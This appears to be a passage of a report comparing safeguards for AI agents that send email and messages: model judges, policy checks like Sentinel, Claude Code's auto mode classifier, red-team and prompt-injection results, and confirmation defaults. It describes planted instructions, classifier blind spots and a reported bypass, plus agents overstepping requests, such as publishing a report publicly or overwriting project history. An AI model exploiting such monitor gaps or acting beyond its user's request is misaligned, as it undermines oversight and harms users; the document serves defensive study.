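They argue that Datalog rules can't fill this gap. PCAS, a Datalog monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, has a published airline policy in which code checks for consent by searching messages for keywords. If the list contains only "yes" and "confirm", the code may miss a customer who writes "sounds good, book it". A language model handles such wording better, but its judgement can also be wrong. FORGE lets rule writers add a trained classifier for such questions, which combines the two approaches but doesn't remove the risk of misjudgement.

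PolicyGuard was tested on customer service, where the person talking to the agent is also the one whose consent counts. An agent that handles someone's messages has separate conversations with the user and with other people, and only the user's consent counts. If Robb's buyer writes "he already said I could come round", a checking model that reads everything as one dialogue might mark the consent requirement as met. A developer who adapts the method should therefore label which words came from the user. If the software already keeps a fingerprinted approval, it should rely on that record for consent to send, and use the dialogue only to check steps that aren't recorded anywhere else.

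### A model that applies written rules

Google's semantic governance policies, offered as a preview in November 2026, let a company state a rule in plain English and have a language model apply it. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, an administrator can write a rule of up to 5,000 characters and apply it to one tool or to everything an agent does.

When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and passes it to a second model that acts as judge. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the judge receives the user's prompt, the conversation so far, the available tools, the written rules and the proposed call. It checks that the call matches what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If either check fails, the gateway removes the call and returns a reason to the agent.

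#### Unreleased results

Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes an example from Google. A finance team has an agent that can search the shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The team's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority".

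An employee has the agent email the results to the company's controller, who oversees its accounts. To apply the rule, the judge has to determine whether the message contains unreleased results, whether the company has published its earnings, and whether all recipients are at example.com. The message does contain unreleased results, and the earnings haven't been published yet, but the controller has an example.com address, so the email passes.

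The next email goes to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account. The judge denies it because the rule forbids both addresses, and would do so even if the investor had signed a confidentiality agreement or the chief executive had asked for the email. In a third case, the agent reads a planning document with hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The rule about results doesn't cover deletion, but the comparison with the user's request stops it because the user never asked for it.

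Only the first of the three questions, whether the message reveals the results, needs a language model. Ordinary code can compare dates and check the recipient's domain. A model used as a judge has to get the earnings date from the text it receives, and Google advises putting such facts in the agent's instructions. If the company postpones the announcement and nobody updates the instructions, the judge may treat the results as already public. A careful team would therefore use code to block outside recipients and supply the date, and use the model to detect that a message such as "we'll beat last year comfortably" reveals the results.

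The rule may also be broader than intended, since it allows an email to every employee at example.com. A company that restricts results to a few people before publication should name those people or a group in the rule, not a domain.

#### Where the judge can go wrong

Google software engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Help Net Security, wrote that the verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model. She recommends reviewing verdicts in a dry run, in which the engine blocks nothing, and using the policies alongside other controls. In the setup Google's documentation describes, fixed permissions and rate limits likewise stay in place beneath the judge.

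Comparing an agent's action with the user's request is less precise when the request is vague. Google gives the example of Jordan, who tells an agent, "Read my new emails each morning and process what you can." A message from Sasha then instructs assistants to forward all incoming mail to an outside address and say nothing. The judge should deny that, but "process what you can" provides little basis for the decision. If Sasha had asked for a copy of last week's price list, Jordan's request would not make clear whether the agent was allowed to send it. A written rule about price lists could specify that.

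The judge also reads the conversation, which can contain an attacker's text. Wang and colleagues see a circular dependency here, because planted text that misleads the agent's model may also mislead the judge. This is a good reason to put the most serious prohibitions in code, where the wording of an email can't override them.

The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model delivers piece by piece, so a developer has to turn streaming off for the check to run. In Google's sample configuration, the gateway refuses requests if it can't reach the engine. A developer who reversed that setting to avoid interruptions would release messages unchecked during every outage. The engine returns only "allow" or "deny", so a company that wants a person to decide doubtful cases has to build that step separately.

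### Who writes the rules

People who know what is private often can't write an enforceable rule. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 14 let someone specify policies. Formal rule languages are too difficult for ordinary users, so products mostly offer plain-language files, such as CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. The agent's own model reads the file and is supposed to obey it. Baracaldo warns about this "Pretty Please" enforcement, which depends on the model complying, however firmly the user words the file.

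None of the 21 products let users label data by how much they trust it, so users could not have set up a rule like CaMeL's. None of the products had a model check actions against the user's original request, either. Google's preview now does that for companies, but an administrator has to set up a cloud project, a gateway and a policy engine first, so it would not have been an option for Robb, an individual selling a keyboard.

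A rule in plain English can be weak or fairly strong, depending on what applies it. If the agent's own model reads "Never send my address to strangers", the rule is only a request. If a model outside the agent reads it and can block the message, the rule is a real check, though a fallible one. If software translates it into code, the rule is deterministic, provided the translation is correct.

Translating a user's plain-language rule into a formal one is difficult to automate. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, which uses a language model to generate rules and found only about 71% of the constraints it should have. FORGE can also turn plain language into Datalog, but its guarantee covers only the Datalog rule, which may not match what the user typed. Users can't be expected to proofread Datalog, but software could apply the new rule to last month's sent mail and show them which messages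 it would have blocked.

Many personal rules don't need a language model at any stage. Robb had a minimum price, a home address and a set of people he already knew. A settings page with a field for each could produce deterministic rules, such as "block offers below this price" and "send this text only to my contacts". The developer writes the code once, and each user supplies the facts.

In a company, employees, administrators and developers may all set rules, and these can conflict. FORGE resolves conflicts by letting any denial override a permission. Employees could then add restrictions to the company's rules but not remove any, so a badly worded personal rule might block harmless mail but could not release a message that the company forbids.

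## What automatic checks catch and what they miss

Software can apply a rule correctly and still release a harmful message, because the fact that makes the message harmful may not appear in the message or in anything the agent has read. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The agent shares all three files in the folder: a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The third file is a headcount plan with guidance on pay that the HR department had put there temporarily, and only HR staff and managers may read it.

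There was no attacker, the user had the right to share files, and the agent followed the request. The company's records showed who could read the file, but the agent's tools never returned that information.

### A test built on missing facts

Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, built PhantomPolicy, a test set for such cases with 120 invented office tasks, mostly sending email and sharing files. In 60 tasks the requested action breaks a company rule, and in the other 60 a similar action is harmless. The invented company has 30 contacts and 40 documents. Three contacts are named John Chen: an outside lawyer who no longer works for the company, another who still does, and an employee in legal operations. No file has "confidential" in its name, and no contact record shows that someone has left.

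Some tasks involve writing to a former contact, or sending a supplier the company's legal strategy against that supplier. In others, each step looks fine and only the combination breaks a rule. These are ordinary office messages, so the results apply to email better than results from coding agents do.

Wu and Gong instructed five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to be proactive and skip unnecessary questions, and people reviewed the records of all 600 runs. The agents broke a rule in 286 of the 300 risky runs (95.3%) and in 18 of the 300 runs meant to be harmless. The 95.3% rate is partly due to the test's design, which withheld facts the models would have needed, and the instruction to skip questions probably raised it further. The result still shows that even a capable model can't make up for facts it never receives.

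The table compares three safeguards. The last two had to find the 304 violations among the 600 runs.

| Safeguard | Information it could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Company rules in the agent's prompt | General rules, but no facts about particular files or people | Violations in risky runs fell from 286 to 122 of 300 |
| Content scan | The visible text and files | Caught 122 of 304 violations (40.1%), with 5 false alarms |
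| Sentinel | The company's complete records | Caught 267 of 304 violations (87.8%), with 5 false alarms |

Putting the rules in the prompt helped some models far more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke a rule in 15 of 60 risky runs, and GPT-5.4 nano in 51. A developer who relied on the prompt could lose much of the protection by switching to a cheaper model.

The content scan looked for sums of money, percentages below 25, and words such as "salary", "pricing" and "breach". It was nearly always right when it blocked something, but it missed about 60% of the violations, since most of them contained no suspicious words. Wu and Gong stress that this simple scan is no substitute for a commercial DLP product, which can also use labels and other company data. A commercial product might do much better, though they didn't test one.

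### How Sentinel decides

Sentinel, Wu and Gong's own policy check, keeps a map of the company's people, documents and projects, with facts such as who may read each document. Before an agent acts, Sentinel works out how the action would change that map. In one example, a user has an agent read an overview written for partners, read an internal quarterly report, and then email a summary of both to Tom, who works for an outside partner.

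1. Sentinel allows both reads and adds each document to a list of everything the session has drawn on.
2. When the agent calls the email tool, Sentinel turns the call into two proposed links, one from each document to Tom.
3. It adds the links to a temporary copy of the map.
4. It tests the copy against seven rules. By default, information may flow from document d to recipient r only if scope(d) ≤ scope(r), where External < Team < Internal < Restricted. The overview passes because its label allows partners to read it. The report fails, because its scope is Internal and Tom's is External.
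5. It blocks the email. Breaking one of the milder rules produces "clarify" instead, which puts the question to the user.

One of Sentinel's milder rules applies when another contact with the recipient's name belongs to the current project. At Nora Lind's building firm, this rule could trigger the question "Did you mean the other Daniel?" Sentinel also treats everything the agent has read as a possible influence on the email, so it can block a harmless message for the same reason CaMeL's labels can.

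Sentinel handles confidential information that the user typed into the chat less well, because it can't trace that information to a document the agent read. It searches the outgoing text for sums and percentages that also appear in confidential documents. This search would miss "about a fifth" if the agent wrote that instead of "21%".

#### What happens when the records are incomplete

Sentinel achieved its 87.8% catch rate under favourable conditions. Wu and Gong wrote the company, the rules and the test cases, and they gave Sentinel every fact it needed. They also ran it over completed records, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do after a block. However, the score is strict in counting "clarify" as a miss. Sentinel gave that answer in 10 of the 37 cases it missed, and a real product would have asked the user in those cases.

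To test how much the records matter, Wu and Gong deleted people and documents from the map at random. In this simulation, Sentinel caught every violation when the records were complete, 86.8% on average with 90% of the entries, and 51.6% with half of them. Deleting only the outside contact with the most connections lowered the detection rate by 23.3 percentage points. Sentinel raised no false alarms at any level of completeness, so all its errors were the dangerous kind, in which missing records led it to let a violation through.

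That default would be a poor choice for an agent that writes to strangers. The man who bought Matt Robb's keyboard was not in any company directory, so a check with no record of him had no basis for withholding Robb's address from him. Wu and Gong propose answering "clarify" when a relevant person or document is missing from the map. This would reveal the gap, but an agent that mostly writes to new people would then ask about nearly every message.

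Wu and Gong compare Sentinel with user confirmation by argument alone, without an experiment. They argue that confirmation interrupts legitimate work, encourages people to approve without thinking, and fails when the user doesn't know which files are sensitive. The last point is convincing for the onboarding folder, because someone who had asked for the whole folder would probably have approved "Team Reference Sheet" too. But no users took part, so the paper can't show how many violations people would have stopped. Its cases also favour software because they concern company rules that software can look up. Users would have the advantage in cases that depend on private facts missing from company records.

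### How auto mode judges a tool call

Claude Code's auto mode uses much less information about the world than Sentinel does, and has far more users. It blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's comparison with paid testers. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions in the terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan.

Most actions never reach the model that judges them, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic explained in March 2026 that reading files and editing them inside the project don't require the classifier's review. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services do, so the classifier would normally review an email sent through a connector.

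The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes all the agent's other text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as the text of web pages and emails, because an attacker would plant instructions there. This addresses Wang and colleagues' concern that text that misleads the agent may also mislead its judge.

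This protection can also hide the agent's mistakes from the classifier. Suppose Nora writes "Send Daniel the revised quote", and the agent looks up Daniel in her contacts and picks the wrong one. The classifier would receive her request and the address, but not the contact list, so it couldn't detect that there was a second Daniel. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in coding. If the user never named a particular job on a server, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

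The classifier's first stage is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action and often clears it. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to the user.

#### What it may never approve

As of October 2026, Anthropic's documentation puts the classifier's rules in a fixed order.

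1. A "hard deny" blocks the action whatever the user has said.
2. A "soft deny" blocks a risky action unless step 3 or 4 applies.
3. An "allow" rule makes an exception to a soft deny.
4. An explicit request from the user also overrides a soft deny, but only if it describes the exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not permit the agent to overwrite the shared history of a project, whereas "force-push this branch" does.

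Auto mode's built-in hard deny blocks data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it and asked the user what to do. This error resembles sending a message to the wrong audience, and the classifier could detect it from the destination alone.

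Companies can write their own hard denies in ordinary language, but their list replaces the built-in rules unless it includes a marker for the defaults. Because the classifier is a model, even a hard deny can fail. For a prohibition that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a separate permission rule, which ordinary software enforces before the classifier runs. If the classifier produces no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

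#### What the agent reads, and what it delegates

A separate probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning but leaves the text in place, so the protection depends on the agent heeding the warning. A planted instruction succeeds only if it gets past the probe, the agent follows it, and the classifier allows the resulting tool call.

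Auto mode also checks the tasks that one agent hands to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised. The classifier therefore examines the task before the handover, when it can still compare it with the user's real request. If Shane Mac's balances leaked because his finance agent passed them on, a check at this point could have stopped it, provided that his bots had worked under one such system.

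### When the call doesn't show the effect

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a check can miss when it judges a call by its text. It introduces 102 coding tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command, which differs only in the code inside the tool.

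The agent did harm in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks with no check and in 62.7% with auto mode. The researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so these figures don't measure the product Anthropic sells.

The paper's own system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and reports what changed. A model then decides whether to keep the result. The table shows how the same model judged the tasks when given different sets of information, all of which included the full conversation.

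| Information about effects | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The model's own prediction | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| A report of what actually happened | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model needed the report to tell harmful commands from harmless ones. Without it, the model could avoid harm only by blocking most harmless commands too. Wu, Chen and colleagues built both the tasks and the winning system, and the tasks contain the kind of hidden harm that Caper detects. Still, false alarms fell so sharply that it seems safe to draw the main conclusion that a check without the facts must either let harm through or block too much.

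An email has fewer hidden effects than a shell command because its wording appears in the call. Caper tries out a command and then undoes it, which software can't do with an email. But software can check the frozen copy used for fingerprinting, which already includes the group members and the contents of attachments.

### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for an early version of auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier.

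| Test data | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The second pass removed nearly all the false alarms but let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so these figures no longer describe the current product.

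The reason for the misses is likely to matter for longer. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent to an action it didn't cover. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history. Robb's dispute with Meta similarly depended on how far his permission went.

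#### Apollo Research's attacks

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the files and destinations involved. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

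The result on the unseen attacks is more valuable because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them. The 7% also includes attacks that Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Its August article doesn't give a new false-alarm rate, so it's unclear whether the improved classifier also blocks more legitimate work.

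Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists questions that the tests raised for anyone building such a check, including what it means for a user to authorise an action and how much the check should be allowed to read. More context helps the check judge but also gives an attacker more ways to influence it.

#### Planted instructions

Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. In a real setting, a successful attack could have leaked private data, moved money or stolen a password. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

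Without the check, the same models failed in only 0.09% of attempts, or two successful attacks in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720. Because the check had almost nothing left to catch, the test is weak evidence of what it adds. It is better evidence that the models themselves have become hard to mislead with this kind of attack.

Without a check, attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran without restrictions, and in 5.83% when its automatic reviewer was on. In that product, the reviewer was associated with about 70% fewer successes. OpenAI had already released a newer version of the reviewer when Anthropic published the figures.

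All the attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who can see how the current system responds and adjust the wording might succeed more often. Running 72 scenarios ten times each is also a less varied test than running 720 different attacks.

#### Flagged sessions

For the third evaluation, Anthropic took real Claude Code sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

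The difference is large, and it held at every level of severity. But the study was observational, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The selection of sessions could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flagged sessions in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous attempt, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's rate. The grader was also a model, and it may misjudge what a user wanted for the same reasons the classifier does. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often agents do serious harm overall.

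### The objection to checks that can vary

Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that he was "unconvinced by prompt injection protections that rely on AI" because their results can vary. He prefers a sandbox, where ordinary software limits which files an agent can open and which network addresses it can reach.

His objection is strongest when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past a check, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. This is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and Apollo's 7% is an average over different attacks. But a miss rate that seems tolerable for accidents may be far too high for an inbox that anyone can write to.

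A deterministic rule would return the same result on all ten attempts, but that result can be wrong. The content scan in PhantomPolicy used fixed patterns and consistently missed most violations. However, a developer can find out in advance exactly what a deterministic rule blocks.

After the August results, Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. He concluded that agents should not have access to data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relayed a security researcher's report of bypassing auto mode in most attempts, and again recommended isolation.

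An agent whose job is to write to people is harder to isolate because it needs some way to get messages out. The nearest equivalents to isolation are limiting it to a fixed list of recipients or giving it no send tool. A model-based check can then look for subtler problems within those limits.

Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live computer systems. The closest equivalent among messages would be one whose effects the user can't undo, such as a binding offer to a customer.

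### Which failures a check can detect

Sorted by the six kinds of failure that an agent's message can have, the limits look like this.

| Failure | A check can detect it when | Only the user can tell when |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | The person is new, off the list or not allowed to read the content | Both Daniels may receive the quote, but Nora meant one of them |
| Disclosure to the right person | The text matches a registered fact, or its source has a label | The fact is harmless in general but private in this conversation |
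| False statement or unwanted commitment | A record contradicts it, such as a calendar or a minimum price | No record exists, or the record is out of date |
| Message nobody asked for | Nothing the user wrote could cover it | A vague standing request might cover it |
| Prompt injection | The planted text changes the recipient or adds an action that a rule forbids | The planted request looks like ordinary business |
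| Too many messages | The count exceeds a limit | The user may really want 400 invitations |

Excessive volume is the easiest of these problems for software to catch, because it only has to count messages. Software can also do well against prompt injection when a rule limits where the information may go, however persuasive the attacker's wording is. Wrong recipients and improper disclosures are moderately hard to catch, and success depends on the records available. Someone with a personal mailbox usually has far fewer records than the invented company in PhantomPolicy.

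False statements and unintended commitments are the hardest problems for automatic checks to catch, and these tests cover them least. PhantomPolicy tests whether a message breaks a company rule, and auto mode's published results come from coding. Neither measures whether a message is true or whether the user meant to make the promises in it.

Suppose Nora's agent writes to Daniel, "We can start on Thursday." Software can check her calendar and block the message if she is away that day. If Thursday is free, the message will pass, even though Nora may be keeping the day open for another customer or waiting for Daniel to pay his last bill before she agrees to anything. A model could flag the sentence as a promise and hold the message for her to review, but unless she has written down her reasons, it can't determine whether she wants to make that promise.

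## Deciding which messages a person must see

Software can do five things with a draft such as "We can start on Thursday". It can send the message at once, send it after a delay, hold it until the user, Nora Lind, decides, ask someone else to decide, or block it. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who could recognise it.

### Five outcomes for a draft

Sending at once takes nobody's time, and it suits most drafts because most are harmless.

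With a delay, the software notifies Nora that the message will go out in ten minutes unless she cancels it. She has to act only if something is wrong, so a delay takes less of her attention than a question. But the software treats her silence as consent, so the delay protects her only if she sees the notice in time.

If the software asks Nora instead, the message waits until she answers. The difference matters most for work that runs while she sleeps. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a guide to an agent that can work on a schedule, warns that users who are offline may be unable to stop an unintended action. A ten-minute delay at 3 am would give Nora no real protection, whereas a question would hold the message until morning. By then, however, a reminder about an 8 am delivery might be useless.

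Asking someone else makes sense when the user lacks the knowledge or authority to decide. In Wu and Gong's example of the onboarding folder, the user had no reason to suspect the "Team Reference Sheet", but someone in HR would have recognised it. But the second person also reads the message. If a company's software had sent Shane Mac's bank balances to a colleague for review, the review would have leaked them.

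Blocking a message requires no one's attention, but it also stops harmless messages. A block does less damage if the agent learns the reason and can redraft the message, for example by leaving out a home address. The user may also be able to reverse a block. According to Anthropic, Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and the user can approve one so that the agent may try again.

### Grounds for choosing

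Six features of a draft help to decide between these outcomes.

| Ground | Little reason to ask | Good reason to ask or block |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | "See you at 9", which a second message can correct | A home address, which nobody can take back |
| Recipient | A colleague or a regular customer | An outsider to whom the user has never written |
| Sensitivity | A delivery time | A profit margin or a bank balance |
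| Commitment | "Thanks, I got the plans" | A price, a start date or an acceptance |
| Volume | One reminder | An invitation to 400 people |
| Untrusted text | The agent read only the user's request | A stranger's email supplied the recipient's address |

A useful test of whether a message is reversible is whether a follow-up message could repair the damage. Chi separates safe from risky actions by asking whether closing a browser tab would undo them, which is less useful here because every sent message fails that test. Deleting a Slack post removes the text, but Mac's managers had about two hours to read his.

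The grounds also matter in combination. A price sent to a regular customer is routine. The same price sent to a new address that the agent found in an incoming email may be the work of an attacker. Software can handle combinations by working through an ordered list and stopping at the first match. Nora's might look like this:

1. Block the message if it contains private material and an untrusted email supplied the recipient.
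2. Ask her partner if it quotes more than 20,000 dollars.
3. Ask Nora if it goes to a new outside recipient, names a price or a start date, contains a fact she has registered as private, or has more than 20 recipients.
4. Delay it by ten minutes if a standing instruction triggered it and she made no request that day.
5. Otherwise, send it.

The list names prices and start dates because "any commitment" would include even telling a plumber "Thursday works". A developer could instead assign points to each ground and have the agent ask the user when a draft's total passes a limit, which would catch drafts with several mild warning signs. But Nora could not easily predict which drafts a points system would send without asking her, whereas she can read five rules and notice what is missing.

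### The case for confirming every send

Chi argues that an agent should always need confirmation to send email, even after six months without a mistake. Trust depends on the input as well as the agent, and an agent that has sent invoices correctly for a month can still read a planted instruction tomorrow. Chi also warns against adding the confirmation later, because by then users are used to giving a task and walking away, and the extra step feels like a loss. He writes that a thousand clicks a year are worth making to guard against one serious incident.

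The rule is easy to build and explain. It needs no labels or contact records, so it suits a personal mailbox, and it lets the user catch mistakes that no software could recognise. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*, a review by an outlet that doesn't sell agents, also recommends approving each email.

Asking for confirmation may rarely prevent harm, since Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Chi concedes that a user who faces five dialogs in a minute will click through them unread, which he considers worse than having no dialog. He suggests grouping requests into batches and letting users answer a dialog with a single key. The single key saves time, but it also makes careless approval easier.

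Chi's article also recommends an exception, under which the agent asks the user before sending email outside the company's domain but not within it. That would greatly reduce the number of questions, but the same exception applied to Slack would have released Mac's balances to his managers.

### The case for letting policy decide

People who favour automatic checks compare them with how users handle confirmation prompts in practice. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A product that requires confirmation may therefore lead users to turn the prompts off, leaving them with neither confirmation nor automatic checks.

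According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of prompts that they were bypassing all permission checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a block. The check therefore intervenes fairly often, but this figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified, and Anthropic selected the example.

Arcjet's *Human approval is not a security policy* argues that policies are more consistent than human approval. A policy gives the same decision whenever the tool, its inputs and the identity behind the call are the same, whereas a click records one person's decision on one occasion. A company can also examine a written policy before anything goes wrong, which it can't do with an employee's future approvals. Arcjet sells software that enforces such policies, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

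The argument is weakened by drawing nearly all its numbers from coding. Anthropic lists dozens of actions that auto mode blocks by default, and one entry fits messages well. It says the classifier should block sensitive details in content sent to other people unless the user's own message authorised those details for that recipient. In Matt Robb's sale, this rule might have held back his address, because he had allowed its disclosure through a setting and not in a message about that buyer. But the list has no entry for a price below the user's minimum or a promise the user never made.

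Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. A programmer can often correct a wrong guess before anyone else sees the code, but if Nora's agent guesses which Daniel she meant, the wrong man may have the quote before she finds out.

A faulty policy rule also releases the same kind of bad message for every employee until someone corrects it, whereas one employee's careless approval releases only one message.

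### The case for a short fixed list

A middle course is to require confirmation for a few kinds of action and leave the rest to policy. Arcjet recommends that software first deny whatever the policy forbids, then ask a person to confirm a small set of irreversible actions, such as charges, public code changes and emails to customers. Similarly, 9to5Google reports that the agent in Google's Chrome browser asks before it opens certain banking and medical sites, signs in with a saved password, completes a purchase or sends a message.

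With a fixed list, users know in advance which actions they will be asked about. Asking fewer questions also lets each screen show more detail and gives users time to read it. If ordinary code decides what is on the list, an attacker's wording can't lead a model to skip the question.

This works well for a browser agent that occasionally sends a message. For an agent whose main job is email, a list that includes "sending messages" would require a person to confirm every message. Arcjet's narrower "a mail to a customer" would still cover most of what Nora's agent writes, but it would leave out messages to colleagues, so only the policy could stop the agent from posting a bank balance in the company's Slack.

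A list for a mail agent should therefore name risky features of the message instead of the act of sending, as the third rule in Nora's list does. Ordinary code can recognise a new recipient, a registered fact or a large group. Recognising a start date in free text is harder and may need a model, so this part of the list will sometimes fail to trigger a question.

### What products do by default

#### Claude and Gmail

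When Anthropic let Claude send email through Gmail in August 2026, Claude asked users for approval before sending. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* explains that tools that only read mail start as "Always allow", while tools that write or delete start as "Needs approval". Some users were still uneasy. One quoted by TechRadar feared that Claude might reveal costs or another client's intellectual property to a client.

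On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the Pro, Max and Team plans would move to auto mode the following week. A late-October version of Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* still described approval as the default for every send, reply and forward, and did not mention auto mode.

By late November, Anthropic had changed the article. Claude now asks by default only "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode it can send, reply to and forward email without asking, unless an automated check flags the action or the user's organisation requires approval. So the October change did affect email. If someone on a Pro plan opens a new session and leaves the settings alone, Claude may now send an email that nobody has read. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions, and tells users who want to approve emails themselves to choose Manual mode or, where available, set the tool to "Always ask".

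Companies also have other ways to require users to confirm actions. In Claude Cowork, which is meant for longer office tasks, Anthropic turns off the "Always allow" option by default on Team and Enterprise plans for tools that can change things, so members approve these tools for each task. It is unclear whether members are still asked in auto mode. One approval could also cover several emails, because it applies to the whole task. Claude Code has a stricter control. If an organisation sets a connector's tool to "ask", calls to that tool go directly to the user for approval and the classifier never judges them.

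Anthropic's *Release notes* state that before Claude can send email in Microsoft 365, a company's administrators must consent to the extra permissions and turn on the write tools. Claude can read messages in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat, but cannot post them.

Anthropic's advice for its browser agent is more cautious than its default. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* tells users to stay close, or to consider manual approval, for work with real consequences, such as "messages sent as you". Yet the Cowork side panel starts in auto mode. The guide also lists the actions that need permission in every mode: changing permission settings, granting authorisations and typing potentially sensitive information into a website. Sending a message isn't listed, although a message containing a bank balance might count as typing sensitive information.

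#### When auto mode starts asking again

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes as soon as the user approves the action.

Three blocks in a row may mean that the check is too strict, or that planted text keeps steering the agent towards the same harmful email. In the second case, the user has to judge the same kind of action that the check has just blocked three times. A user who thinks the prompt is routine may approve the email and turn automatic sending back on, so the prompt should give the reasons for the earlier blocks.

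If nobody is available to ask, as in a scheduled script, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work. This is the safe choice for email, as long as someone later learns which messages were not sent.

#### Workspace Studio

Until August 2026, automated workflows in Google's Workspace Studio could draft emails but not send them. Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced the ability to send emails and two ways to restrict it.

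An administrator can require confirmation for any step that shares data outside the company, and can also set data loss prevention rules that apply only under stated conditions. Quinney (2026) explains in *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* that a rule checks the data the workflow accessed, the data it used and who can see the result. It can then allow the step, require confirmation or block it. A company could block emails to outsiders that use a file labelled "Financial", require confirmation for those that use customer records, and allow the rest.

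CaMeL's labels would block the message "Thursday works" because the agent had also read the cost sheet. The distinction between accessed and used data could solve this problem. How well it works depends on how reliably Google can determine which data went into a sentence, and neither announcement gives figures for that.

The rules come with certain Enterprise, Education and Frontline editions, but not with the Business editions that a small company is likely to buy. On a Business edition, Nora's firm could require approval for every outside email but couldn't use the rules to limit approval to risky emails, so it would face more prompts than a larger firm that has the rules.

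Studio asks the workflow's owner to approve messages. This works well if the owner wrote the workflow for personal use. But if a whole department relies on it, the owner may have to approve messages about customers they have never dealt with.

#### Gemini

Google's assistant Gemini uses a separate model-based check to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* calls this check the Action Safety Agent. It sits between the model that plans the task and the outside websites and tools. Before an action that would change something, it compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. If the action would have a real-world impact, Gemini pauses and asks the user to confirm. Another check, at the start of the task, blocks abuse such as spam and bulk messaging.

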